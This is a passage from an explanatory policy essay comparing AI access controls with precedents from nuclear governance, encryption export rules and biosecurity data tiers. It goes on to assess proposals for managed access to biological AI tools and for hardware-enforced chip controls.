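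The US government also relies more on this kind of monitoring now. It used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years, but has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers keep searching for new arrests, debts and other warning signs. Running these searches for millions of people is fairly easy, but humans still have to investigate the results. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the backlog of alerts needing an investigator grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026.

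A developer that admits thousands of users after a quick identity check will face the same difficulty, because its staff have to investigate the users its software flags.

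## Where the comparison still holds, and what else AI access resembles

AI models fall short of all five conditions to some degree, so the rules for anthrax, plutonium or secret files cannot be applied to them unchanged. The older rules may still offer lessons, and they may suit some kinds of AI better than they suit a general-purpose chatbot. There are other precedents to learn from, including the US government's attempt in the 1990s to control encryption software.

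### What people use nuclear history for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, accepts that the two technologies are very different. AI is software, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. But she argues that people use the comparison in three ways that don't require the two to be closely alike.

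The best-known concept borrowed for AI is mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war that would destroy both. In the AI version, each great power could sabotage the other's AI facilities, so neither dares to race for dominance. Another borrowed concept is more useful for access rules. A study of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles argues that inspectors need technical differences between permitted and restricted AI systems. This is close to the fourth condition for graded access, that a reviewer can tell permitted work from forbidden work.

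People also look to nuclear history for warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it saw it as an attempt to lock in the American lead. Proposals that would freeze one country's advantage in AI could fail for the same reason. Hatz also describes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Soviet spies got through the project's security, and Ord concludes that even a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas to rivals. A developer therefore shouldn't put off safety work hoping that secrecy will give it time later.

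The comparison's remaining use is to make bold proposals respectable. In the 1940s, senior officials seriously discussed giving up national control of atomic energy, and that precedent makes it easier to discuss an international monopoly on the most powerful AI chips today.

Hatz's review is better evidence of how people use the comparison than of how well it works. She selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so people who found none are less likely to appear. Nuclear weapons also arrived only once, so nobody can test which decisions in the 1940s mattered.

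### What the critics' arguments reach

Several critics reject the nuclear model outright. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that plutonium and enriched uranium give off measurable signatures, so inspectors can find tiny traces of secret work, but software leaves no comparable traces. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, which gives inspectors a threshold to monitor. There is no such threshold between a model that helps design medicines and one that helps design nerve agents.

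These are strong arguments against an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency that inspects models as the real one inspects plutonium, but not against drawing warnings from nuclear history. Hatz considers it useful to find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, which is true, but mainly because people keep proposing the policy. The lesson of the Manhattan Project's spies would be worth knowing even if nobody had compared AI to a bomb.

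AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat it, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, the borrowed term "proliferation" is misleading for AI, because it suggests a threshold that a country crosses once. A restriction on a closed model usually protects a lead of some months over models that are already public.

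The same commentary objects to the bold proposals on practical grounds, because work on a nuclear-style agency takes time away from ordinary rules for medicine, banking or aviation. Hatz replies in effect that policymakers already use the analogy, so scholars should examine it. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show that a nuclear-style institution deserves the effort.

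The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to share safety technology, as the Americans shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Hatz finds the most optimism among writers who study the regulation of nuclear power stations. They recommend, among other things, that an operator must show that its risks are below a set limit before it goes ahead. This principle can apply even where there is no material like plutonium to count, and Anthropic moved in a similar direction in 2026 when it went from fixed lists of controls to arguments that its models are safe.

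### Managed access to biological tools

The case for transferring actual rules is strongest for biological AI tools, which are programs trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a tool does far fewer things than a chatbot, so people can estimate its hazard from its purpose and training data before anyone tries to misuse it.

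In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a proposal for grading these tools, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It is based on interviews with developers, funders and security experts. It has four risk levels, and the checks on users depend on whether they want to download the whole model or only use a hosted version.

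| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many proteins or genomes, not validated by experiment | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
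| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments on variants | Identified users with a specific project | Identified users with a reason to need it |

From level 2 upwards, hosting a tool lowers the checks by one level, because the host can monitor what people do and keep the safeguards in place. The microbiologist would have to prove her identity to use a hosted level 4 tool, perhaps on a video call, and show that she belongs to the scientific community, for instance through her publications. She would also have to document her project if she wanted to download the tool, and the developer might ask a colleague to confirm her plans. DNA suppliers check more than this when somebody orders a dangerous sequence, and often ask for a signature from the institution's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for software because it produces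 designs, not physical material.

The scheme's weakest part is that it allows downloads even at level 4. The licence would forbid sharing, but Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 even though Meta, too, had approved researchers one by one. Carter and Butchello also suggest a safer option, in which approved users work with the weights on protected servers that prevent copying.

A less obvious weakness of Level 2 is that users can download a general genome model, which may be fairly harmless at release, and fine-tune it on dangerous viruses. A download at this level can require as little as an institutional email address. To grade such a model properly, a developer would have to consider what other people could turn it into.

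Many developers may also be unable or unwilling to run the checks. A small university laboratory has to pay for servers and lawyers, and the student who set up the system may leave. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees warns that universities reward researchers for publishing code and weights openly, and that most committees wouldn't give similar credit for a restricted release. The checks can also favour people at rich, well-known institutions over equally honest scientists elsewhere. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms, which would help with the costs, but some foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the American government.

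### Grading the data instead

If a tool's code and training data are both public, a competent group with enough computing power can train its own copy, so withholding the weights achieves little. Another proposal is therefore to control the data. It appears in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. A longer paper by an overlapping team, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives the details.

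The proposal sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. Most biological data would be BDL-0, with no restrictions. The genetic sequence of an ordinary animal virus would be BDL-1, and measurements of which species a virus can infect could be BDL-2 if the virus belongs to a family that might cause pandemics in animals. Data on what makes human viruses spread, kill or escape immunity would be BDL-3. BDL-4 would cover data on variants that do these things better than known natural strains, in families that could cause a human pandemic.

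The name BDL deliberately recalls the biosafety levels (BSL), but Bloomfield and colleagues say the two systems are otherwise unconnected. A BDL-3 dataset does not have to come from a BSL-3 laboratory. Keeping the systems separate avoids the confusion Anthropic risked when it borrowed both the biosafety levels' numbers and some of their logic.

The controls get stricter with each level. At BDL-1, the holder of the data keeps logs and limits how much each user can download. BDL-2 adds accredited identities and hardware login keys. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, users need to be screened or have their plans approved first, and they work in a trusted research environment. They send their code to a secure computer where the data stay, and staff check what comes out. Researchers in England already study health records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. Nobody has shown that the method works for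 training large AI models, which needs far more computing power.

Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. When developers left viral data out of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Euronews (2026) reports that the Evo 2 team excluded the data to prevent people from using the model to develop biological weapons, and that developers had no expert guidance at the time on which data to leave out.

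But some members of Bloomfield's team later fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting unfamiliar viral sequences and variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Leaving data out of a model whose weights are public therefore protects people only while the missing data are hard to get. Many viral sequences have been public for years, so the proposal covers only newly created data, and its value depends on how much those data add to what anyone can already download.

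Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how a virus behaves are especially valuable, because cells and organisms are so complex that a genetic sequence alone is a poor guide to how easily a virus spreads or how much harm it does. They call for more experiments to test this assumption. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will do, and if that approach keeps improving, the levels will need revision.

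Another objection is that lifting restrictions during an outbreak might take too long. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and vaccine designers were using the results. Much of that work might have been classed as BDL-3 or BDL-4, and a committee would have had to release it before anybody knew how serious the virus was. Governments could write an automatic trigger into the rules, such as a confirmed cluster of cases of an unknown disease. This would be faster than a committee, but it would sometimes release data that turned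 out to be dangerous and not urgently needed.

### How the two proposals meet the five conditions

| Condition | NTI's framework | Biosecurity Data Levels |
|---|---|---|
| The item stays put and its loss shows | Only hosted tools stay put, and a copied download leaves no gap | Partly: the top two levels stay on secure computers, and logs or decoy data may reveal a theft |
| Using it requires having it | No, and hosted users face lighter checks | Partly: approved users can train on data they never take away |
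| People can grade it before work starts | Mostly, though the method is new | Mostly, if the assumption about valuable data is right |
| Reviewers can tell permitted work from forbidden work | Partly, through project plans for level 4 downloads | Partly, through approval of uses at BDL-3 |
| Users are few, institutional and under one jurisdiction | Few and mostly institutional at high levels, but international | The same |

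Both proposals are strongest on grading. A scientist who plans to measure which mutations help a virus escape antibodies knows before she starts that the results could be dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues would have her classify the data then, and a committee would check her decision by a guaranteed deadline. She could appeal to an independent body, which OpenAI's rejected security researchers could not do.

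Neither proposal can determine a user's intent, since a vaccine designer and a weapon designer may both ask which variants escape immunity. Reviewing projects is more practical in biology than in software security, because the most dangerous tools should have few users, whose projects are likely to last for months. An attacker would also have to turn the design into a live virus.

Copying and jurisdiction remain problems. A file of measurements is as easy to copy as a file of weights, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their system can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. The advantage of narrow tools may also shrink. The *Science* article notes that scientists are already combining biological models with general-purpose reasoning models and AI agents, and the hazard of such a combination is harder to judge from the training data of any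 one part.

### Exporting encryption

Gomes argues that the open weights of general-purpose models are more like encryption software than like uranium-enrichment centrifuges, because anyone can copy the weights.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law treated encryption products as munitions until 1996 (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*). Officials graded them by the length of the key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes, but it would need about 585 years for a 64-bit key. In 1994 the government usually refused export licences for products with keys longer than 40 bits, apart from special categories such as banking software.

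The rules produced odd results. In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook that had computer code printed in it. Officials said he could send the book but not a disk containing the same code. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, spent three years under investigation because foreigners had obtained his encryption program, even though people had posted it only on American sites.

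To comply with US export controls on encryption, companies often made a weaker version of their software for foreign customers. When making two versions cost too much, some sold the weaker one to Americans as well. Foreign firms offered strong encryption of their own. An American research institute estimated in 1998 that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The Clinton administration loosened the rules from 1996 and lifted nearly all of them for retail products in 1999.

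The weakened, export-grade encryption was still causing trouble in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted it and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using it.

Controls on strong encryption delayed its spread, which was one of their purposes, but outsiders can't judge how much intelligence the government gained from the delay. Kehl and colleagues, who wrote for an institute that favours strong encryption, present the outcome as a plain defeat for the government. Restrictions on closed AI models also give people time, and their value likewise depends on how people use it.

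Foreign competitors have reacted to AI controls much as they did to encryption controls. Lawfare reports that after the order against Fable 5, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate.

The comparison with encryption fails in several ways. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption on a home computer, whereas training a leading AI model takes a data centre. Encryption software has to run on the user's own machine to protect her from everyone else, while a developer can keep an AI model on its own servers and refuse requests. Controls on encryption failed even though officials could grade a product's strength by a single number. AI models can also be copied, and they are harder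 to grade.

The biggest difference between encryption and AI models is who gets hurt. Strong encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and its spread made online banking and medical records safer. The people it hindered were largely police and spies who wanted to read messages. An AI model that finds software flaws can protect its users too, but it can also attack strangers directly. The spread of encryption turned out well, but that is weak evidence that publishing the weights of every model would too.

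The dispute over encryption also left a legal argument that could matter for model weights. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the American government, arguing that code is speech protected by the constitution. Lawfare notes that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented him, calls the case a landmark that established this principle, but Kehl and colleagues describe the rulings in this and two similar cases as mixed. It is harder to argue that weights are speech, because programmers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, and nobody can read a trillion numbers that way.

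### Moving the control to chips

If software is too easy to copy, governments could try to control the chips that run it, which would restore part of the first condition. The supply of chips is also concentrated. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China has about 15%.

Like Hurel, Gomes warns that restricting models can push people towards alternatives that nobody monitors. Restricting downloads also doesn't stop customers from fine-tuning the safeguards out of hosted models. He therefore wants open models to circulate while the hardware enforces certain rules. His main example is FlexHEG, a proposed design that would put a tamper-proof enclosure and a special processor on each AI chip to check what the chip is doing without revealing the owner's secrets.

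He proposes to begin with three rules:

1. Chips used for any training run above a set size produce a signed record of how much computing it used.
2. The most capable models run only on approved chips, in a fixed number of copies.
3. Chips report regularly that they are following the rules, and lose some of their abilities if they miss a report.

An international body modelled loosely on the IAEA would check the records and investigate anything suspicious. Its inspectors would account for computation much as IAEA inspectors account for plutonium.

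The rule about recording large training runs would miss attempts to strip a model's safeguards, because those take very little computing. Gomes himself identifies this gap in European law, where regulators pay most attention to models that took a great deal of computing to train. He also suggests limits on unapproved chips, but these would have to be extremely tight to catch something so small.

The rule about approved chips conflicts with his own case for openness. If the most capable models run only in a fixed number of approved copies, people can't freely download and adapt them. The rule might let a developer distribute a locked model more widely than it does now, but that is different from publishing the weights.

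Controls on new chips would not cover the chips people already own, but Gomes argues that they would gradually cover most of the world's computing power. If the total doubled every year and every new chip had the controls, only an eighth of the total would be uncontrolled after three years. That would hinder anyone trying to train a new leading model, which takes huge numbers of recent chips. It would do much less to stop someone from running an existing model, because the old chips would still work and could run better models each year as software improved.

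Critics doubt that even the supply of new chips will stay controllable. AI Frontiers points to smuggling and expects Chinese companies to catch up in manufacturing, while better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about limiting who can train the most advanced models, but they think it is nearly impossible to stop a released model from spreading. Sastry and colleagues, who made much of the case for controlling chips, accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

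The technology isn't ready either. Today's secure computing environments run mostly on ordinary processors, and in tests that Gomes cites, AI chips were on average 12 times as fast. Smaller models can run in these environments now, but the largest can't run at a useful speed.

The US government has tried to build a control into hardware before. In 1993 it announced the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each kept half of the key, so that police with legal authority could listen. The encryption method was secret, and only two of the 320 public comments were favourable. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could keep the encryption and disable the government's access, and the plan collapsed.

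Gomes's proposal avoids some of these mistakes. Outsiders could inspect the FlexHEG design, several parties would have to agree before anyone could disable a chip, and the rules would expire unless governments renewed them. He acknowledges that a government could still use such controls to watch researchers or shut down computing it disliked. Even allies might hesitate to buy chips that someone else can switch off, especially after the sudden loss of Fable 5 in June 2026.
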